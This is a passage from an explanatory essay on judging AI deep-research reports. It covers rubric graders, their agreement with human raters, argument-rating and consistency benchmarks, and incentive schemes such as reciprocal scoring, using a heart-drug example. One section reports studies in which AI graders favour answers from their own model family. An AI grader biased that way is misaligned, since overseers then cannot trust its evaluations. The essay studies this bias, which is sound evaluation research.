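The systems failed most often on implicit criteria, which cover what a well-informed reader would expect but the question does not ask for. For example, Sharma and colleagues say that an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or cost. Implicit criteria made up 39% of the rubrics but 45% to 49% of the failures on an average question. Criteria about synthesis, such as drawing a conclusion from several studies instead of listing them, accounted for at least a quarter of the failures on questions that had such criteria.

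This is a discouraging pattern for the foundation, which may not know to ask whether the blood marker predicts anything.

### Checking the grader against people

An automated grader receives the question, the report and either one criterion or the whole rubric, and returns a verdict on each criterion. To test the grader, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people who apply the same criteria.

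Simple agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If people decide that a report satisfies 90 of 100 criteria, a grader that always answers "satisfied" agrees with them 90% of the time. Many studies therefore use macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the grader's verdicts of that type that people agree with, and recall is the share of people's verdicts of that type that the grader reproduces. The grader that always answers "satisfied" has an F1 of 0.95 for "satisfied" and 0 for "not satisfied", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

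Nine people judged 303 reports for ResearchRubrics. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their verdicts with a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 without partial credit and 0.53 to 0.57 with it. ResearchRubrics concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. It probably does, but some drop was likely anyway, because adding a third verdict lowers the score for random guessing from about 0.5 to about 0.33 when the verdicts are equally common.

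The wording of the criteria also mattered. Adding short examples raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, while letting a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a particularly careful version of this design. Two annotators with PhD-level training judged each of 3,695 report-criterion pairs without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 without partial credit and 0.81 with it. These figures are probably higher in part because the criteria cover only whether a report includes a particular fact, which is easier to judge than whether it has synthesised its sources well.

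### Asking whether a score is "reasonable"

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated grader to compare DualGraph, Microsoft's deep research system, with other systems. To validate the grader, five people with research experience read ten reports, five from DualGraph and five from OpenAI's system. Each person saw the grader's score and reasoning for 254 criteria and marked them "reasonable" or "unreasonable" for each criterion. They chose "reasonable" in 1,238 of 1,270 judgments, or 97.5%.

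This figure is not comparable with a macro-F1 of 0.76, and it almost certainly overstates how often the annotators would have given the same scores themselves, because a person can find a score reasonable without having chosen it. Suppose a cardiologist would give each of two reports 6 out of 10 for coverage but would accept anything from 4 to 8. If one grader gives them 4 and 8 and another gives them 8 and 4, the cardiologist would approve all four scores, even though the graders rank the reports in opposite orders.

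Seeing the score first also makes people more likely to agree with it. In the ScholarQA-CS2 follow-up, near-experts often switched to the grader's answer after seeing it. Objecting takes more effort than agreeing, since an annotator has to find a flaw in the grader's argument about a long report.

Another reason for caution is that the DualGraph annotators rarely objected to the same score. Their 32 objections fell on 29 different criteria, so at least 26 of the 29 had only one objector. All five annotators approved 88.6% of the scores, close to the 88.1% expected if each had objected to a random 2.5%. Shi and colleagues report an agreement of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that stays high when nearly all verdicts are the same. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, would be below 0.1.

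The annotators therefore barely agreed on which scores were wrong. Perhaps the grader made almost no mistakes and the annotators objected by mistake, or the annotators approved most scores without checking them closely. Planting some wrong scores among the grader's real ones would have shown which explanation was right, as the DeepFact team did with false claims to test its doctoral students.

### Learning rubrics from experts' choices

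Experts can compare two reports much faster than they can write a rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers had already discarded the weaker candidate reports, so few of the choices were easy.

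During training, the model read a question and wrote a weighted list of criteria. A second model then scored both reports by that list. The first model received a reward if the experts' choice scored higher and a penalty if it did not, along with smaller rewards and penalties for the quality and format of the list. Lv and colleagues wanted these rubrics mainly as a source of rewards for training report-writing systems, but they also tested them on about 565 pairs that the model had not seen:

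| Method | Share of pairs where it picked the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| One general rubric, written by people, for all questions | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 scoring each report without a rubric | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 writing a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Rubrics learned from experts' choices | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance. Having GPT-5 write a rubric for each question worked only slightly better than having it score the reports directly, so splitting a judgement into criteria does not by itself bring it closer to the experts'. The learned rubrics did better, although each figure has a margin of error of about four points either way. The strongest model in TASTE also matched researchers' choices only 60% of the time, on a much smaller set of proposals.

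### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Any two of the experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit for a grader that learns from the experts' choices, which would put 65.7% close to the best possible result. The limit could be much higher, because the grader predicts the majority verdict of three experts, which is more stable than one person's opinion.

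Two extreme cases show how much this matters. In the first, every expert recognises the winner in 43% of the pairs and picks at random in the rest. Two experts then agree 71% of the time, and no grader can do better than 71%, because it cannot predict the random picks. In the second, every pair has a slightly better report, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. Two experts again agree about 71% of the time, but the majority of three experts picks the better report 92% of the time, so a grader that always picked it would match the majority 92% of the time.

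In both cases, all three experts would be expected to agree on about 57% of the pairs. This is close to the 57.8% that Lv and colleagues observed, so we cannot use their result to tell which case is closer to the truth. The true limit probably lies between 71% and 92%. The learned rubrics have achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing if the limit is 71%, but little more than a third if it is 92%.

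Even the right limit would apply only to predicting which report experts choose. In the DeepFact study, experts working alone missed many planted errors. A grader that caught such errors would sometimes choose a different report than the experts did, and a test like this one would count that as a mistake.

### A rubric with 300 criteria

DRBench Pro builds its rubrics from Wikipedia, which avoids the cost of writing them by hand. Starting from an article such as the one on the Cray-1 supercomputer, Claude Opus 4.8 selects links to related articles, then links from those, up to three steps away. Each selected link becomes a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The system under test receives only a general question about the topic. The benchmark has 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per question. The model calls used to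 build it cost $1,611, or about $11 per question.

The score combines breadth, which gives equal weight to ten directions a report could take, and depth, which rewards following a chain of related facts. For example, a report on roguelike games might say that the genre began with the game Rogue, that a character's death in it was permanent, and that players copied their save files to get round this. Among 16 systems whose reports date from July and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. OpenAI's older o3 deep research system scored 49.4%. The 67.7% from ResearchRubrics is higher only because that test is different.

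The benchmark's agreement with experts depended heavily on how the grader's verdicts were combined. Three experts rated 72 of the reports from 1 to 10 for overall quality. Kendall's correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's score was 0.75, but it fell to 0.51 when the same verdicts were scored as the share of criteria each report satisfied. About 80% of the criteria lie three links away from the starting article, so a simple count mostly rewards remote details. The experts had also rated each report's breadth and depth, which may have brought their overall ratings closer to a score built from those two qualities.

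### Position, length and family

Automated graders also have biases unrelated to the rubric. The easiest to detect is position bias. If a grader compares two texts and changes its choice when they swap places, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four graders compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the graders had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their choices, depending on the grader and the prompt's layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the original article.

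Position bias varies widely between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second text in Claude Haiku 4.5. The bias persists with longer texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of the pairs in one set. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the bias. Zarei and colleagues also let the graders answer "equal" and had them consider each criterion before choosing, and these two changes together cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. A grader that uses a rubric to score one report at a time avoids this bias.

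Length bias is harder to separate from quality. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners averaged 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When Zarei and colleagues held all summaries to the same share of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary can include more of the article.

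Rubrics may also favor longer reports, which have more room to satisfy criteria. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.25. But longer reports don't always score higher. In DRBench Pro, Perplexity's deep research reports averaged almost 9,000 words and scored 46%, while Grok 4.5 scored 51% with about 1,700.

Graders may also favour text from their own model or its family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this on tasks where a program can check whether an answer satisfies each criterion. It compared how often graders passed their own failures with how often they passed those of unrelated models. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Both rates were low, because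 GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly overall. On a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 graders favoured their own answers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

Self-preference was milder with rubrics than in direct comparisons between two answers. It could still shift scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. Negative criteria were especially vulnerable. Using a panel of graders from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, found that graders ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other graders did. Seven of its eight graders still favoured their own answers when they had no rubric. However, Zarei and colleagues found no overall sign of the bias in the one model that both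 wrote and judged summaries.

A model could also gain an advantage when another model from its family writes the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the DRBench Pro rubrics, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. To test for this, *DRBench Pro* rebuilt the rubrics for ten cases with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 5 still led, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its score fell from 57% to 40%. With only ten cases, the narrower lead could be due to chance. The large drop in score shows that a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the rubric.

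### What the authors did not foresee

Suppose the foundation's cardiologist writes an excellent rubric that covers trial results, bleeding, price and the doubtful marker. A deep research system then finds that A reacts badly with a common diabetes medicine, which a third of the intended patients take. This could be the most valuable finding in the report, but it earns no points because the cardiologist did not know about the reaction when writing the rubric. If the rubric also has a negative criterion for straying off the subject, a careless grader might even deduct points for it.

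Every kind of rubric is limited in some way by the sources used to make it. DRBench Pro can reward only relationships that appear in its selection of Wikipedia links, so a report gets no credit for including a trial published last week. ResearchRubrics depends on what three people thought of, and they had to foresee even the implicit criteria, which are implicit only for the system being graded. A learned rubric may pick up preferences that experts never wrote down, but it learns them from earlier questions and may miss what is unusual about a new one.

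The cardiologist could read a few reports before finishing the rubric and add any relevant points it lacks. The rubric would then include the diabetes medicine if one of those reports mentioned it. But it would also partly reflect the reports it is supposed to judge, and it would still omit anything that both the cardiologist and those reports had missed.

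## How can reasoning be judged when the answer is unknown?

The foundation cannot yet check the report's recommendation of drug A, but it can already score whether the objections to the report are good, whether the system's answers are consistent with each other, and whether a cardiologist can predict what other careful cardiologists will conclude. Each of these checks leaves certain errors undetected.

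### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers have never settled whether utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, is correct, but its supporters and opponents often agree about which objections to it are serious. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this kind of agreement to build a test for AI models, now known as LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It covers what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method of resolution, but which people can make progress on by debating arguments.

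Each item starts with a position text, which argues for some view. One or more critiques attack it, and experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. The main ones are:

- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique states is true.
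- Clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.

The raters also note irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to one issue, and they give an overall score.

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of the position a critique refutes. Suppose a critic of the foundation's report objects that no evidence shows that lowering the blood marker prevents heart attacks. The case for A would fail without that assumption, so centrality is 1. If the critic's reasons are good but not decisive, strength might be 0.5, and the product is 0.5. Another critic proves that the report misquotes A's price. That critique could get full marks for strength, correctness and clarity, but with a centrality of 0.1, its product is 0.1. Two cardiologists who disagree about whether to fund A could still agree on all of these numbers.

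Centrality also depends on what else supports the conclusion. In an example from the rubric, a position has two independent reasons behind it, either of which would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of being right. The conclusion has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason would lower that to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only that reason has a centrality of about 1/3. Under the rubric, appeals to authority, such as pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, earn no credit for strength.

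### The is/ought example

One position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. Its argument is roughly that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is plausible but wrong. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejects morality altogether could accept it. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

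Three experts rated both critiques. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, also rated the mistaken one:

| Scale | Mistaken critique: experts | Mistaken critique: Claude Opus 4 | Sound critique: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95–1.00 |

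Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to derive a moral conclusion from facts, so a test that scored only conclusions would give them the same score. The model's written reasoning mentions a well-known fallacy, hiding moral content in supposedly factual premises, but includes no check of whether the first premise is an example of it. A report on heart drugs could contain the same kind of mistake if it dismissed a study because of a standard objection that does not apply to it.

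### How reliable the ratings are

To test reliability, four people rated 52 critiques of 19 position texts, and two others rated some of them. All six first worked alone. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings about their disagreements, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique itself. The team measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's average final rating, combining the scales so that 0.1 means roughly a tenth of the scale:

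| Rater | Distance from the average final rating |
|---|---|
| People, before discussion | 0.081–0.127 |
| People, after discussion | 0.058–0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison favours the people, because their own final ratings are part of the average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques rated by both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld, two of the dataset's creators. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

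The discussions resolved most large disagreements, and raters could agree on a critique's strength even when they held opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of a text which argues that poverty does not reduce freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed them at birth, and suggests that the two are equally unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique 0.70 to 0.78 overall, but Cooper, who found the comparison less convincing, gave it 0.35.

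Cooper's opinion counts for more than anyone else's because Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 dataset and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the current one. The current dataset has 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 critiques have only one rater, who is nearly always Cooper. A model can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with one person on a point where other experts would have agreed with it. Rechecking helps with careless errors, but it cannot remove a view that the rater sincerely holds. On the 52 test critiques, Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123. A second look before the discussion, with AI ratings available for comparison, cut the difference to 0.077.

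Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could also do fairly well on the dataset by recognising a critique's style rather than judging its quality, because the AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, the same team combined LMCA with two other tests into a single score from 0 (random guessing) to 100. LMCA makes up 60% of the score. ACCoRD, a consistency test, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, each make up 20% (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

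The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Its developer, Anthropic, had collaborated on the index. The index's estimated ceiling is about 91 instead of 100 because the experts' ratings are noisy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, even an ideal judge would reach only about 85 on LMCA, where the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the combined ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

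Most of the remaining gap is in LMCA and ACCoRD. On DTBench, where Epoch AI says random guessing would score 40%, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. Scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so newer models may already have passed 73.6. In September, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used LMCA as one of five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5.

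A high score on LMCA shows that a model rates critiques much as these experts do, but not that it can find the important critique of a forty-page report on its own. Cooper and colleagues have a way to test that, though it is not yet part of the index. One model writes a new critique of a position text, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues describe the new ratings as fairly accurate. The foundation could copy this method by having its cardiologists rate three objections to the report, then using a model to rate fifty more.

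### Testing whether answers fit together

Suppose the foundation asks the deep research system, in separate sessions, how likely A's large trial is to succeed, and how likely it is that the trial succeeds and regulators then approve A. The system answers 40% and 45%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the trial succeeds in every case where both things happen. The foundation has therefore found an error four years before the trial ends, although it cannot tell which number is wrong or whether both are.

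A stricter check uses conditional probabilities. Suppose the system instead gives a 60% chance that the trial succeeds, a 50% chance of approval if it does, and a 45% chance of both. These answers pass the simpler test, because the chance of both is no higher than the chance of success. But the chance of both should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

The size of the error has a natural measure in money. Imagine that the system had to buy or sell bets at the prices its probabilities imply. A trader could sell it a bet on success and approval for 45 cents, which pays $1 if both happen. The trader could also buy a bet on approval for 50 cents, which pays $1 if A is approved and returns the stake if the trial fails, along with half a bet on success for 30 cents, which pays 50 cents. The trader's gains and losses, in cents, would be:

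| Outcome | Bet on both | Bet on approval | Half-bet on success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial succeeds, A is approved | −55 | +50 | +20 | +15 |
| Trial succeeds, A is not approved | +45 | −50 | +20 | +15 |
| Trial fails | +45 | 0 | −30 | +15 |

The trader makes 15 cents, the gap between 45% and 30%, whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed profit, in a market where prices move as the trader buys. Errors near 0% or 100% get higher inconsistency scores. For example, 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite add up to 90%, while 50% and 60% add up to 110%. Both pairs are off by 10 points, but the first scores more than five times as high.

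### Did consistent forecasters turn out to be more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency today predicts accuracy later. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all about events in mid-2024. They then built sets of logically related questions, put each question separately to forecasters based on eight models from 2024, and compared the forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate:

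| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y if X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(X and Y) fits the limits set by P(X) and P(Y) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question reworded, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(X or Y) fits the limits set by P(X) and P(Y) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
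| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Rewording a question or asking for the probability of its opposite is easier, but these checks predicted accuracy on only one set. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66.

These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that is unrelated to forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the combined figures in the table. The foundation might therefore have learned nearly as much from a general capability score as from all ten checks together, though less than from the conditional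 check alone.

A forecaster can pass some of the checks by answering 50% to every question, which helps to explain why the checks differ. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a forecaster passes three of them, including negation and paraphrase. Working through the other rules brings the total to seven of the ten. The forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and not 0.5, as well as the double conditional check and a check on how the probability of "X or Y" breaks down. Those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because a forecaster cannot pass them just by staying close to 50%. On the website questions, however, the "X or Y" check had a correlation of only 0.20.

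Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by adjusting its answers to related questions to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. They also published 3,000 checks for questions that will take longer to settle, covering events due by 2028.

### Why a consistent forecaster can be wrong

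Consistency rules limit only how answers relate to each other, so countless sets of wrong answers satisfy them. Suppose A's trial has a 30% chance of success. One forecaster gives success 90% and failure 10%, which is consistent. Another gives success 35% and failure 75%, which is inconsistent because the two add up to 110%. On the question of success, the consistent forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.57 and the inconsistent one 0.21, where lower is better.

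They are more useful when a question connects the report's conclusion to an assumption behind it. Suppose A can prevent heart attacks only by lowering the blood marker. Unless the trial succeeds by luck, its success would mean that lowering the marker prevents heart attacks, so the trial should be no more likely to succeed than that assumption is to be true. If the system gives a 70% chance of success and, in a separate session, a 50% chance that lowering the marker prevents heart attacks, the mismatch exposes the unsupported inference that claim-by-claim checking missed. But a system that gives the assumption a 90% chance passes this test even if lowering the marker doesn't prevent heart attacks.

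Consistency may be an even weaker sign of skill at judging arguments. In *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld slightly reworded 398 LMCA critiques and measured how much models' ratings changed. Across 32 models, those whose ratings changed more tended to be worse at LMCA, but the correlation was only 0.38, and including one very inconsistent model cut it to 0.19. The same comparison across 116 combinations of prompts and settings for GPT-5 Nano gave a correlation of 0.24, which would account for about 6% of the variation in skill. For the older Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was close to zero. Noisy measurements probably lowered some of these figures.

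GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models in the experiment. In LMCA's 2025 results, its rankings of critiques were no better than random.

### ACCoRD

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) applies consistency tests to questions that may never have an agreed answer. It collects probabilities or preferences between options from separate copies of the same model, then checks whether the answers satisfy a logical rule. For example, a model should not prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The dataset has almost 14,000 rules of 18 types, which models wrote and an automated process filtered. However, only the 567 rules that the researchers checked themselves count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

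People need to check the rules because a wrong rule would penalise a correct model. The rule in the marker example could easily be wrong, since it assumes that A has no other way of preventing heart attacks. Cooper and colleagues consider inconsistency on a set of questions a good sign that people cannot, by default, trust a model's reasoning about them. A perfect consistency score would not show that the reasoning can be trusted.

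### Paying people to predict other people

The foundation wants to reward its cardiologists for accuracy but cannot until the trial ends. Reciprocal scoring rewards them now for predicting what other good forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

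Karger and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether this makes people less accurate, using questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, which they were told would be measured by a Brier score. The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes but had to match the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, who answered the same questions. A control group entered a lottery for the prizes, so accuracy made no difference to their chances.

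The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower is better. Even the control group's median is negative, because a few very bad forecasts raised its mean.

| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across the range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
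| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, the Brier and reciprocal groups performed almost identically, and the reciprocal group clearly beat the control group. On forecasts of the whole range of likely outcomes, the Brier group did better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03), which improved on the control group by about two thirds as much as the Brier group did. Participants in the Brier and reciprocal groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

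This is good evidence that predicting other people can motivate honest work, but the conditions were favourable. The participants knew that the panel was made up of proven forecasters, so trying to find the right answer was a sensible way to match the panel. The questions were also about quantities with plenty of public data, and the answers arrived within four weeks. Two panels of cardiologists guessing each other's views about a trial four years away would have less to guide them.

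### Why the truth should be the easiest answer to agree on

People who want to match each other need a focal point, an answer that each expects the others to choose. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, asked to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three settle on one of these answers, nobody gains by switching alone.

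Accuracy becomes the focal point when at least one forecaster, say Anna, always does careful work and the others know that someone will. The prize must also be worth the effort, and everyone must believe that careful work would lead them all to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too, so they will give the answer that careful people reach. That answer is likely to be true only if careful people tend to be right.

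Each of these assumptions can fail. If a cardiologist believes that A has a 70% chance but expects the other panel to say 50%, the best answer for the prize is 50%. A cardiologist who cares equally about the prize and the truth, with equal penalties for missing either, would answer 60%. Private information creates the same incentive. To win the prize, someone who has read an important paper in Japanese should ignore it if nobody on the other panel will have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the paper, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, for a team of 50, compared with 81% for two cardiologists.

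Karger and colleagues then used the method on a question that no later outcome could settle directly. They asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence because the scoring rewarded it.

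*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes similar scoring for other qualities that are hard to measure objectively, such as how insightful an explanation is. This is closer to what the foundation needs. The foundation could ask a cardiologist to predict how a separate panel would rate the report's main argument, and pay more for a more accurate prediction.

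### Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how common each answer will be. It rewards people for predicting accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 100 cardiologists predict, on average, that 85% of them will choose A and 15% will choose B, but 70% choose A and 30% choose B. Since B is twice as common as predicted, everyone who chose it gets a bonus of ln(30/15), or about 0.69. Those who chose A get ln(70/85), or about −0.19.

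In theory, the method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who prefers B usually expects B to be more common than supporters of A do, and so thinks the group will probably underestimate B. The theory assumes a large group with similar starting beliefs. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

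Peer prediction needs only one opinion from each judge. It converts that opinion into a forecast of what another judge will say, and scores the forecast. Suppose past reviews show that when one cardiologist finds a report sound, another calls it sound 80% of the time. When the first finds it unsound, the second still calls it sound 30% of the time. A verdict of "sound" then counts as an 80% forecast that the other judge will say "sound", and a verdict of "unsound" as a 30% forecast. If the other judge is honest, someone who finds the report unsound can expect a Brier score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.46 for lying. Lower scores are better, so honesty gives the better expected score. But if both judges agree always to answer "sound", each scores 0.04, which is better than either could expect by being honest.

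### Do these methods reward a shared error?

One objection is that a group can agree on something false, and a system can be consistent about it. For example, nearly every cardiologist might trust A's blood marker, which later turns out to be worthless.

The objection is strongest against reciprocal scoring. A cardiologist who has realized that the marker is misleading might give the trial a 30% chance when the other panel's median is 70%. If the penalty is the squared difference, that forecast receives a penalty of 0.16, while repeating the panel's 70% receives none. The method therefore discourages disagreement from the one person who could have corrected the others. Peer prediction has the same weakness.

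Bayesian truth serum can sometimes do better. If 30 of the 100 cardiologists know about the marker's problems, and know that most of their colleagues don't, they will choose B but predict that most will choose A. B then turns out to be more common than predicted, which draws attention to the minority. But an answer can also be unexpectedly common for bad reasons, and the method cannot help if nobody has noticed the problem.

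The result of argument ratings depends on whether somebody writes the critique. Cardiologists who trust the marker may rate an attack on it as weak, but they would still have to rate the attack as highly central, because the case for A depends on the marker. The foundation would learn which assumption to investigate, even if the strength rating was misleading. High agreement among raters, including the six in LMCA's reliability test, would not reveal such a mistake.

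A system gains nothing on a consistency test by repeating the majority view. The test can even expose a popular error if the system's other answers conflict with that error, as they did when the system gave the marker a 50% chance and the trial 70%. But a system that treats the marker as reliable in every answer would pass, and comparing it with a second AI system helps less if both make the same errors.

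Karger and colleagues' main defence is to choose forecasters who have already proved accurate on questions with known answers. For the foundation, the relevant track record would be how well its cardiologists predicted the results of earlier trials of drugs that had also looked promising on a blood marker.

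## Can questions from the past, whose answers are now known, serve as a test?

Consistency tests give the foundation something to measure while it waits for A's large trial, but only outcomes can show which forecasts were right. Other drugs were once at the stage A is at now, and some of their large trials have already ended. In a backtest, the foundation would ask the deep research system about those older drugs, let it see only what people knew at the time, and score its answers against what later happened.

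### How to run a backtest

Suppose the foundation knows of 40 older drugs that had lowered the same blood marker in mid-stage trials by the end of 2018. It could test the system in four steps:

1. Fix a cut-off date, here 31 December 2018, and choose the questions by a rule that someone could have applied on that day. "Every drug of this type with a large trial planned" is such a rule. "Drugs that our cardiologist remembers" is not, because people remember the successes.
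2. Freeze the sources. The foundation copies papers, registry entries and news reports as they stood on the cut-off date into an offline archive, and the system can search nothing else.
3. Generate the report, including a probability that the drug's large trial will succeed, and store it before anyone compares it with the result.
4. Score the probabilities against the results, and do the same for a simple rule that involves no research.

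The simple rule of giving every trial the same chance of success matters because it can do surprisingly well. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) covers 120 trials with at least 10,000 participants each, most of them apparently on heart disease. Only 33 showed a statistically significant benefit on their main outcome. Knowing only that rate, someone could give every trial a 27.5% chance and get a Brier score of 0.20 without reading a single paper. A system that scores 0.20 on similar trials is therefore no better than the simple rule.

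The procedure scores only the report's forecast, which may be one sentence in forty pages. A report can contain bad reasoning and still correctly predict that a drug will succeed, so the foundation needs to test the system on many old questions before it can learn much from the score.

### Meta-analyses against the large trials that followed

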